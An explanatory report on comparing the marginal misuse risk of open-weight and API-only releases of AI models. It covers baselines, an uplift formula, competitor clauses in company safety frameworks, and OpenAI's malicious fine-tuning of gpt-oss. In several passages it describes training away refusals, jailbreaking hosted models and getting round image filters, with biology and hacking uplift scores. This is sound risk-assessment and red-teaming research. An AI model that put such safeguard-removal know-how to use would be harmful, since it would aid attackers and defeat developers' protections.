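# Open Weights or API-Only Release: How to Compare the Marginal Risk

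## Open weights, API access and marginal risk

A large AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very big file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, and the final weights contain what it has learned. Anyone with the file and hardware large enough to load it can run the model, so the developer of a capable new model has to decide who gets the file.

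Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent and unusually large example. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary PC, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Moonshot withheld its complete training data and parts of its training process, so outsiders can use and alter K3 but could not rebuild it. Licence terms also vary widely between models, and there is no single accepted definition of an "open" model, as Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) points out.

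The developer can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on those servers, and the answer comes back. Because every request passes through the servers, the developer can screen it, record it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. Chat apps work the same way.

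Moonshot released K3 first as a hosted service and then as open weights, all within a month. Three days after the hosted launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A host can also refuse service to a suspected malware author. Once the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Moonshot could no longer deny anyone access to them.

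### The steps between closed and open

Developers can release a model to different degrees. The position paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists several ways release can vary: which parts of a system the developer shares, with whom, for what purposes, and how these choices change over time.

At the closed end, a developer uses the model only inside the company. With vetted access, the developer also lets in outside users it has chosen. Anthropic, for example, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release but lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A public API is available to almost anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API, as OpenAI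 did for GPT-3.5 in early 2024. A customer submits new examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model further on them. This lets the customer change how the model behaves, but only on the developer's servers and with methods the developer permits.

With a gated download, the developer shares the weights, but only with people who meet some condition. Meta released its LLaMA language models this way in March 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form and accept a non-commercial licence before they could download the weights, which quickly leaked. With an open download, such as K3's, anyone can download the weights.

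Developers also change how they release models. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages between February and November 2019, starting with a version with 124 million parameters and ending with one with 1.5 billion. It was worried about mass-produced disinformation but found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. Alibaba has recently moved in the opposite direction. Its Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families, but the company released its latest flagship without weights. However, no developer can close a model after releasing its weights.

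Kapoor and colleagues divide models into open and closed, a split they themselves call reductive. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the code and data or restricts who may use the model (by age, say) and for what. They count all other models as closed, from those used only inside the company to those offered through a public API with fine-tuning. This split puts the line where it matters most for misuse, at the point where the developer gives up exclusive control over what people do with the model. But "closed" covers releases with very different defences, so anyone comparing a model with a "closed release" has to specify which kind they mean.

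### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models. The benefits of openness and its dangers come out of the same five.

Open weights give broader access than an API. People excluded by the licence can still obtain the weights, because developers can hardly verify or enforce such limits. However, running the model takes skill and hardware, and K3 requires a powerful multi-GPU server.

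Users who have the weights can also customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, prune parts of it, or train away the refusals that the developer built in. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with filters against sexual imagery. Users easily got round them, and pornography from offshoots of the model soon spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. Kapoor and colleagues note that similar problems arise when a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model through an API.

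People who run a model on their own hardware don't have to send data to the developer or anyone else. This privacy is a large part of the appeal of local use in health care and finance, but criminals can benefit from it too.

The developer cannot revoke access to weights it has released. It can ask the sites that host them to take them down, which stops further downloads from those sites, but existing copies still work and people can share them through peer-to-peer networks.

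Finally, monitoring is weak. If a user runs the model at home or on rented general-purpose cloud servers, its developer sees nothing by default. Dedicated hosting companies, which run open models for paying customers, do know which models they are running, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. For a model of K3's size, this could cover a good deal of ordinary use, but an attacker with money can run the model elsewhere.

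### Marginal risk and how to assess it

These properties are reasons for concern, but they don't show how much harm a release would add. Kapoor and colleagues use pandemics as an example. An open language model can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, which researchers have treated as a serious risk, but much the same information is on the public internet. Listing everything harmful that a model can produce would therefore overstate the effect of releasing it.

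Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

*marginal risk = risk after the open release − risk under a stated alternative*

The stated alternative is the baseline, which may be the world as it is or some other way of releasing the model. The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated marginal risk. A model can be dangerous and still have a low marginal risk if the people who would misuse it already have something as good. Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea only to deliberate misuse and leave aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves seize control.

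They propose six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Spear phishing, which means writing scam emails to fit a particular victim, is a convenient example for showing how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, describes how an attacker would carry it out, and says who the attacker is and with what resources: here, perhaps, low-skilled fraudsters who leave the writing to a language model.
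2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters sent convincing emails long before language models, and the assessor needs to know how much damage they already did.
3. Establish the existing defences. For phishing these include spam filters and the protections built into email services and operating systems; for other threats they may be laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assessor asks whether open models let fraudsters do something new or overwhelm the defences, or whether they only duplicate what was possible before.
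5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Defenders adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models, so today's filters are only a starting point.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate for phishing might rest on the belief that writing the email was the hard part, or that models will keep getting cheaper to run.

The order matters because nobody can judge the evidence in step four without the groundwork in steps two and three. Researchers had often skipped that groundwork. Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of them.

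The studies had different gaps. Hazell, writing on spear phishing in 2023, specified the threat clearly but said little about how well email services and operating systems stop such messages, and nothing about how open models would get past those defenses. Musser's 2023 analysis of disinformation compared the cost of evading monitoring on closed models with the cost of using open ones, but left out the cost of distributing the propaganda, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably outweighs the cost of writing it. Seger and colleagues, also in 2023, discussed malware without considering what an attacker could get from a closed model by fine-tuning it or jailbreaking it (finding an input that makes it give help its safeguards are meant to block).

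Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily a flawed one. None of the six studies contains enough evidence on its own to show that open models increase the risk to society, but their incompleteness does not show that the added risk is small. In their own preliminary analyses of two threats, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one and considerable for the other. The sample is also limited to seven studies, none later than 2023, and they concern models much weaker than K3.

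The framework has limits, which its designers spell out. It covers known kinds of misuse and cannot account for risks that nobody yet understands. It also provides no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against the risk, so an assessor who completes all six steps still has to decide whether to publish.

### When the alternative is an API

Most of the framework uses a world without open models as its baseline. In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues add that an assessor may choose a different baseline, including a hypothetical one, and give the example of a more restricted release through an API. Anyone who makes that comparison has to examine how good the API's defences are and, they write, "not assume that closed releases are intrinsically more safe".

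When a developer has decided to release a model and is choosing between open weights and a public API, the marginal risk of open weights is the misuse that the API would have prevented. If anyone can get past the API's safeguards in an afternoon, an attacker gets much the same help from either release, so publishing the weights adds little risk at the time of release, however dangerous the model is. But if the safeguards stop nearly everyone, and the host detects and bans the few who keep trying, publishing the weights removes a real barrier and the marginal risk could be large. Someone has to test the safeguards to find out which case applies, because the label "closed" doesn't show how well they work.

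Weak API safeguards are not by themselves an argument for open release, because they make the API version riskier without making the open version safer. A host can also, at least in theory, restrict or block access when it discovers misuse, which the publisher of open weights cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues supported their doubts about API safeguards with a single citation, to work by Qi and colleagues in 2023, and did not try to measure how much misuse any particular API prevents. They left open how to measure this, and hence how much risk an open release adds over an API release of the same model.

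The question became pressing in July 2026, when K3 came close to the leading American closed models on Moonshot's own benchmarks and officials in Washington considered action against Chinese open-weight models. A large group of technology companies opposed restrictions in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argued, much as Kapoor and colleagues had, that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe". Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic maintains, however, that it has never advocated a ban and that safety testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk.

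## Choosing what to compare an open release with

Two assessors who agree about everything K3 can do can still get very different answers about how much risk its release added, without either making a mistake, if one compares it with a world without language models and the other with the models that people could already download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists four kinds of baseline that AI developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. Without a shared baseline, outsiders can hardly compare marginal risk across companies.

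Five alternatives matter when deciding whether to publish a model's weights: a world without modern AI, the world as it is, the same model behind an API, a later release of the weights, and no release at all. Human performance and the developer's previous model are of little use for this decision, because a model can fall well short of an expert and still help a novice, and attackers can choose from every company's products, including much better ones.

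### What each baseline is for

An assessor who wants to know how much danger AI has added in total compares the release with a world without AI. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a pre-AI baseline and give the example of a world with only the technology of 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate it. The modellers first fill in every number in an attack scenario as if the attacker had no language model, using historical frequencies, past cases and experts' comments, and only then add the model. The main advantage of this baseline is that it stays fixed. But an assessor learns little from it about any one release, because it attributes to the newest model harm that older models already made possible. It also gets harder to estimate as the years before AI become more distant.

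To find out what a release changes now, the assessor compares it with the status quo. While preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with open and closed models that people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports this comparison, in which the open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers added Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product that apparently runs on a version of R1, to see how much browsing tools might improve an open model. They gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not meaningfully intervene once the weights were out.

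A closed model with good safeguards can substitute for an open one only for attackers who can get past those safeguards, so an assessor who looks only at the closed model's capabilities will overstate what attackers already have.

An assessor who compares an open release with an API-only release asks what harm hosting the model would have prevented. The model is the same in both cases, so the main difference is who can get unrestricted help from it.

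A delayed release is the right comparison for a developer that intends to publish the weights eventually and is only choosing when. The added risk of releasing now is what attackers can do in the months they would otherwise have waited, plus the loss of any preparation defenders would have done in that time. The Chinese company Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Several of them work at Z.AI, so this is the company's own account. If tests during a delay go badly, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

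If a developer might keep the model to itself, the alternative to open release is no release. On the day of release, this is the same as the status quo, since nobody outside the company has the model in either case. The status quo stays fixed at that date, but an assessor using no release as the baseline has to estimate how soon other developers would publish an equally good model. If that would take two months, withholding the model delays the public availability of a model that good by two months.

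### When to compare with an API

For a release decision, the best baseline is usually whatever the developer would otherwise do. A company that sells API access will normally sell access to a new model whether or not it publishes the weights, and some attackers will get harmful help through the API. If the assessor compares the open release with a world without the model, the estimate for the weights includes all of that misuse, even though keeping them private would not have stopped it. Moonshot was in this situation when it published K3's weights.

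Tse and colleagues also think that developers are often choosing how to release a model rather than whether to release it. They recommend considering staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, and controlled downloads for approved users before unrestricted publication.

An API release is a poor baseline when the developer has no hosting business. A university group or a small company may be able to train a model but not to run it for thousands of customers, screen their requests and investigate suspicious accounts. Even Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days. Such a developer might license the model to a hosting company. If that is a realistic plan, the assessor should use it as the baseline, with that company's safeguards. If it isn't, the status quo is a better baseline, because comparing the open release with an API that nobody would run doesn't inform the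 decision.

An API release is also a poor baseline when the developer would otherwise shelve the model. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a company in that position published the weights, it could not fairly measure the added risk against an API release it had already ruled out. The harm that the API version would have done is part of the risk that publication adds, and only the status quo or no-release baseline captures it.

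Officials considering restrictions on open weights have to predict what many developers would do under the rule. Some would sell API access to the same models. Others might give up on models of that size or publish from another country, so a single baseline is unlikely to fit all of them.

Developers usually pick their own baseline and can easily pick a flattering one. A company with a weak API can make its open release look nearly harmless by comparing it with that API. An outsider should ask for evidence that the alternative was a real option, such as earlier releases, a working service or published prices, and for the company to name its baseline before it sees the test results.

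### A simple formula

Suppose a group of attackers all attempt the same kind of attack. Without AI, some share of them would succeed. Four quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

- *u* is the uplift from this model without safeguards: how many percentage points it adds to an attacker's chance of success.
- *s* is the uplift from the best substitute, measured the same way.
- *o* is the share of attackers who can use the open weights.
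- *b* is the share who get past the API's safeguards.

Attackers who can't use the model fall back on the substitute. After an open release, then, a share *o* of the attackers have an uplift of *u* and the rest have *s*:

*average uplift after open release = o × u + (1 − o) × s = s + o(u − s)*

After an API release, *b* takes the place of *o*:

*average uplift after API release = s + b(u − s)*

In the status quo everyone uses the substitute, so the average is just *s*. Subtracting gives the two results an assessor usually needs:

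*added by open release over the status quo = o(u − s)*

*added by open release over API release = (o − b)(u − s)*

Both results depend on *u − s*, the model's advantage over what attackers already have. If the model has no advantage, both results are zero, however easy the weights are to use and however weak the API's safeguards are. The strength of those safeguards affects only the second result.

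As an example with invented numbers, suppose *u* is 5%, *s* is 3% and *o* is 0.9. The advantage over the substitute is two percentage points and nine in ten attackers can use it, so open release adds 1.8 points to the average chance of success over the status quo, or 18 more successes per thousand attempts. Against a pre-AI baseline, the same release adds 4.8 points, because that figure includes the three points attackers already had from the substitute.

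The comparison with an API depends on *b*, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If one in ten does, open release adds 1.6 points over API release, almost as much as it adds over the status quo. If eight in ten do, it adds only 0.2. The table shows these two cases and a third, in which only half of the attackers can use the weights. All results are in percentage points and use *u* = 5% and *s* = 3%.

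| Can use the weights (*o*) | Get past the API (*b*) | Open release over status quo | API release over status quo | Open release over API release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The middle row is the most open to abuse. A developer could quote the 0.2 and leave out that both releases make attacks considerably more likely to succeed. Anyone who publishes the comparison with an API should publish the risk the API itself adds beside it.

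In the last row, the API release is riskier. This could happen with a very large model if half the attackers lack the hardware or skill to run the weights themselves, while most can get around a hosted version's refusals. But this result is fragile, because once the weights are public, other companies can offer the model to customers who couldn't run it themselves. Tse and colleagues also point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for less skilled people to download. Both would raise *o*.

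A developer that publishes weights often also keeps selling API access, as Moonshot did. Attackers can then use whichever route works for them, so publishing the weights can't reduce the number who get help. It adds only attackers who can use the weights but would have failed at the API. If the ability to use the weights is unrelated to the ability to get help through the API, these attackers' share is *o*(1 − *b*), and open release in the last row adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 points over the API alone. The −0.6 therefore holds only if the open release replaces the weakly defended API.

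### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the same attackers make the same number of attempts in every case. But a widely publicised new model might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and an API that asks for identification might deter some who could have got past its checks. Neither effect appears in *o* or *b*, so an assessor who expects either one has to estimate the number of attempts separately for each release. The formula also assumes that a successful attack does the same damage whichever model the attacker used.

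It also treats access as all or nothing and gives everyone who gets the model the same *u*. In practice, an attacker who tricks a hosted model may get slow or partial help, while someone with the weights can train the model further for the attack. Tse and colleagues argue that an assessor should judge open weights by the most a well-resourced attacker could get from them through fine-tuning. The assessor can allow for this by using a separate *u* for each kind of release, which can make a large difference. Suppose the retrained weights give an uplift of 6% and the tricked hosted model only 4%, with *o* at 0.9, *b* at 0.8 and *s* at 3%. Open release then adds 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.9 points over the API, compared with 0.2 when both uplifts were 5%.

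Averages can also mislead because the people most able to use the weights may need them least. An expert with a server cluster might gain almost nothing, while a novice who would gain a great deal might be unable to install the model. Multiplying an average *o* by an average *u* would then overstate the added risk, so it is safer to do the calculation separately for each type of attacker. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer.

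The best substitute also matters only if attackers know about it and can switch to it. For those who don't or can't, *s* is lower than tests of the rival model suggest, and the new release adds more risk. If the substitute is better than the new model, well-informed attackers will ignore the release, and its marginal risk is zero rather than negative.

Finally, the formula describes one moment. Over time, *s* rises as better models become available, and *o* rises as hardware gets cheaper. The API's *b* can rise or fall as attackers find new tricks and the host fixes old ones. An assessor might reasonably calculate the result for release day and for a year later.

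*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead assigns each kind of release a multiplier for how far it exposes dangerous capabilities. A public API gets 1 and open weights get 2 at all five of its attacker levels. An API for trusted customers gets between 0.001 and 0.09, with higher values for sophisticated attackers, who might use front companies, stolen accounts or insiders. The multiplier combines access to the model with how much of its capability the attacker keeps, how heavily the attacker can use it, how often misuse escapes detection, and leakage. This covers more than *o* and *b* do, but nobody has measured the inputs, which would include how often identity checks pass the wrong person and how often jailbreaks succeed. The fixed ratio of two to one is also hard to defend. In the illustration above, open release adds nine times as much risk over the status quo as a well-defended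 API but barely more than a weak one, so an assessor who used a general multiplier would be assuming the difference they need to test.

The same is true of all four variables in the formula. Developers can learn about *u* and *o* by removing a model's safeguards and seeing who can use it, about *b* by attacking the API, and about *s* by testing rival models.

### When rivals' models are part of the baseline

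In the status quo, *s* comes from whatever other developers have already released. Alaga and Chen use the term "post-AI baseline" for a baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They warn that each new model may look safe compared with this baseline while the total risk from AI grows to an unacceptable level.

Using the illustrative numbers, suppose five developers publish weights one after another, and each model gives attackers two points more uplift than the best one before it, starting from *s* = 3%. If the same nine in ten attackers can use each model, every release adds 1.8 points over the status quo at the time. A company that accepts up to two points per release would approve all five. After the fifth release, the attackers who can use the weights have an uplift of 13 points instead of three, and the average uplift has risen by nine points. A developer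 could also get a larger increase past the limit by splitting it into smaller releases.

Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the same warning about open weights, that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. They advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

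In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of a limit a company might set, under which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. If the starting point moves up after every release, such a rule doesn't cap total risk. Older industries often do have a cap. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, whatever other manufacturers have achieved. But AI assessors can't yet estimate absolute risk nearly that reliably, and Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, which is a large part of its appeal.

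European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones under a principle called GAMAB (short for the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The resemblance to AI companies' practice is fairly superficial, because GAMAB allows no increase in danger over a good existing system, whereas an AI developer with a post-AI baseline accepts a small increase over the riskiest existing models.

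Defenders of the status quo baseline have a good reply. If attackers can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one prevents nothing. In the formula, *u* equals *s*, so the added risk is zero. The developer would give up whatever good the open model might do without reducing the danger from past releases.

Comparing an open release with another available model works only if that model is a real equivalent. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely,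 since models with different strengths can complement each other. They add that some harms, such as those from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, grow with the number of users regardless of what other models are available.

Substitutes that are only available through an API pose a further difficulty for assessing open weights, because their safeguards can change. Suppose the best substitute is a rival's hosted model with poor safeguards. On release day, publishing equally capable weights adds no marginal risk. A month later the rival fixes its safeguards. If the weights had not been public, *s* would then have fallen for everyone who relied on getting past those safeguards. An assessor should therefore give full weight to downloadable substitutes, which will still be available next year, and less to hosted ones.

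Models that don't exist yet, or that nobody has released, should not count at all. Two developers with equally capable unreleased models could each argue that the other is about to publish, so that each finds a marginal risk of zero, although together they would add the full 1.8 points. Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal case, in which a worker develops mesothelioma after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each owner liable. Williams and colleagues leave open how far this reasoning would extend to AI companies.

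The reply works well for a single decision about a model that adds nothing to the weights people can already download. It doesn't help the assessor decide how much total risk to tolerate, which requires a fixed baseline. It would make sense to report both comparisons, which in the first example means 1.8 points over the status quo and 4.8 over the pre-AI world. Similarly, Alaga and Chen want developers to state which kind of baseline they are using, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

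### Company rules that refer to competitors

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities would require. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the effect of a competitor's model under the versions they examined.

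| Company | Version | Effect of a competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It could adjust its security levels if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
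| Meta | February 2025 | It treated a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It measured uplift over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It measured uplift over public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Anthropic and OpenAI most plainly allowed themselves to reduce safeguards because of a competitor. Google DeepMind's clause concerned protecting the weights against theft. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the effect was indirect, because a rival's model could keep the company's own model below the threshold for stricter safeguards. Meta's wording was the most permissive of these, at least on paper. Under it, if either of two models would be enough for a catastrophe, neither would be classed as critical, because neither is essential.

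Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened this clause in October 2024. It promised that if it ever used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises four conditions for the adjustment. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

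The first and third conditions are hard to meet. A company would have to measure a rival's capabilities, find out what safeguards the rival uses, and work out how far to relax its own. Developers keep some safeguards secret. They also struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having settled whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues worry that companies will make mistakes that suit them, and that even accurate assessments could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

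Companies revise these documents often, so the dates in the table matter. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework, which dated mostly from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In November OpenAI described stricter requirements for moving a model from one stage to the next. The rewrite may change or remove the competitor clause, which has its own section in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*.

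A clause like OpenAI's is weak when the competitor publishes weights. The developer of an open model has so little control over its use that almost any safeguard on an API is "more protective", so the fourth condition would do little to limit how far the company could relax its own safeguards. If a capable open release led several API companies to weaken their safeguards, more attackers would get past those as well. The formula covers only one model, so it would leave out this added risk.

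## Estimating what an attacker gains from the weights

Two of the four quantities in the formula depend mainly on the weights: *u*, the uplift from the model without safeguards, and *o*, the share of attackers who can use it. Developers of open models have reported these less often than the rate at which the finished model refuses dangerous requests, which Google reported for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. That rate describes only the model as released, and an attacker who has the weights can change the model.

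Testing only the published version of a model can miss capabilities that an attacker could unlock by training away its refusals. One of OpenAI's tests asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The company's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals away, it scored 62.5%, compared with roughly 20% for human experts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

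Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers attack their own weights before publishing them, because ordinary tests show only the least an attacker could get. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards grows with model size. If so, a refusal rate is even less informative for K3 than it was for gpt-oss.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

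The researchers who tested gpt-oss call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't have built it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the behavior that scored well.

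Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data. Some of this data consisted of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, because in early experiments it trailed experts most at debugging protocols. The table gives percentage scores on four tests. The expert figures are only rough guides, since each test defines its expert baseline differently.

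| Model | Hands-on lab knowledge | Threat-creation questions | Errors in published protocols | Errors in unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as published | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss fully retrained, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
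| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3 without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Among the open models, the retrained gpt-oss did best on three of the four tests. Its lead was clear only on the unpublished protocols, which scientists wrote for the test from their own laboratory work. On the other three tests, at least one existing open model scored close to it or within the margin of error. The retrained gpt-oss was much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, at finding errors in protocols.

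The study gives two different results for its test of hands-on lab knowledge. Its text puts the retrained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, but the scores in its chart put it 1.2 points behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also gives the 1.2-point deficit. Either way, the two models were about equal on that test.

Training on specialist biology data added surprisingly little. Before that training, gpt-oss with refusals removed and browsing enabled already scored 75.4% on lab knowledge and 66.9% on the threat questions. An attacker who could remove the refusals and connect a search tool might therefore have got most of the gain without spending millions.

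OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, which suggested a small advance over existing open models. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's testing, too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss and concluded that they had caught up, so the status quo baseline had changed before the assessment was finished.

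### The hacking tests and the decision to publish

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They then tested the retrained model on professional-level challenges held out from training. It scored within three percentage points of o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

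They also tried five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to combine several steps. No model, including o3, solved any of them unaided. gpt-oss often lost track of time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, so its problems had more to do with carrying out long tasks than with hacking. It could search the web but didn't try in 74% of attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%.

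The published gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so its refusal training offered no protection against this kind of misuse, and removing the refusals made no difference.

The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

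OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss on two comparisons. It first compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold that the company calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and hacking, even after retraining. The threshold mattered because OpenAI was already treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with models people could already use, and judged the marginal risk small.

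Using o3 as a substitute is less convincing. For biology, the researchers tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. That is a reasonable upper limit, but it overstates what attackers who couldn't jailbreak o3 already had. The open models are the better comparison, and OpenAI's case for a small marginal risk is reasonably strong when based on them.

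### What the test could miss

The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 and overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

The testing could also have missed dangers in gpt-oss itself. The training sets were small and contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The tools around the model were basic, although other researchers had found that models do better when software tracks their progress and divides work among several copies. No one gave the model large amounts of additional biology text, which might have filled gaps in its knowledge.

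Test scores also aren't the same as uplift. Most of the biology questions are harmless substitutes for steps an attacker would find difficult, and the study didn't test human novices. A seven-point lead at finding protocol errors can't go into the formula as *u* − *s*, which measures the chance of a successful attack. The researchers also acknowledge that they ignored differences in how easily people can run or retrain each model. Even if a smaller model scores no higher than a large one, it can add risk by reaching more attackers.

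METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't tell METR what they were. Outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss's published scores came to those thresholds.

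METR also points out a case that the exercise left out, in which a biotechnology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up would intend no harm, but attackers could download a much better biology model. A test on release day therefore can't establish an upper limit on how capable other people will later make the model.

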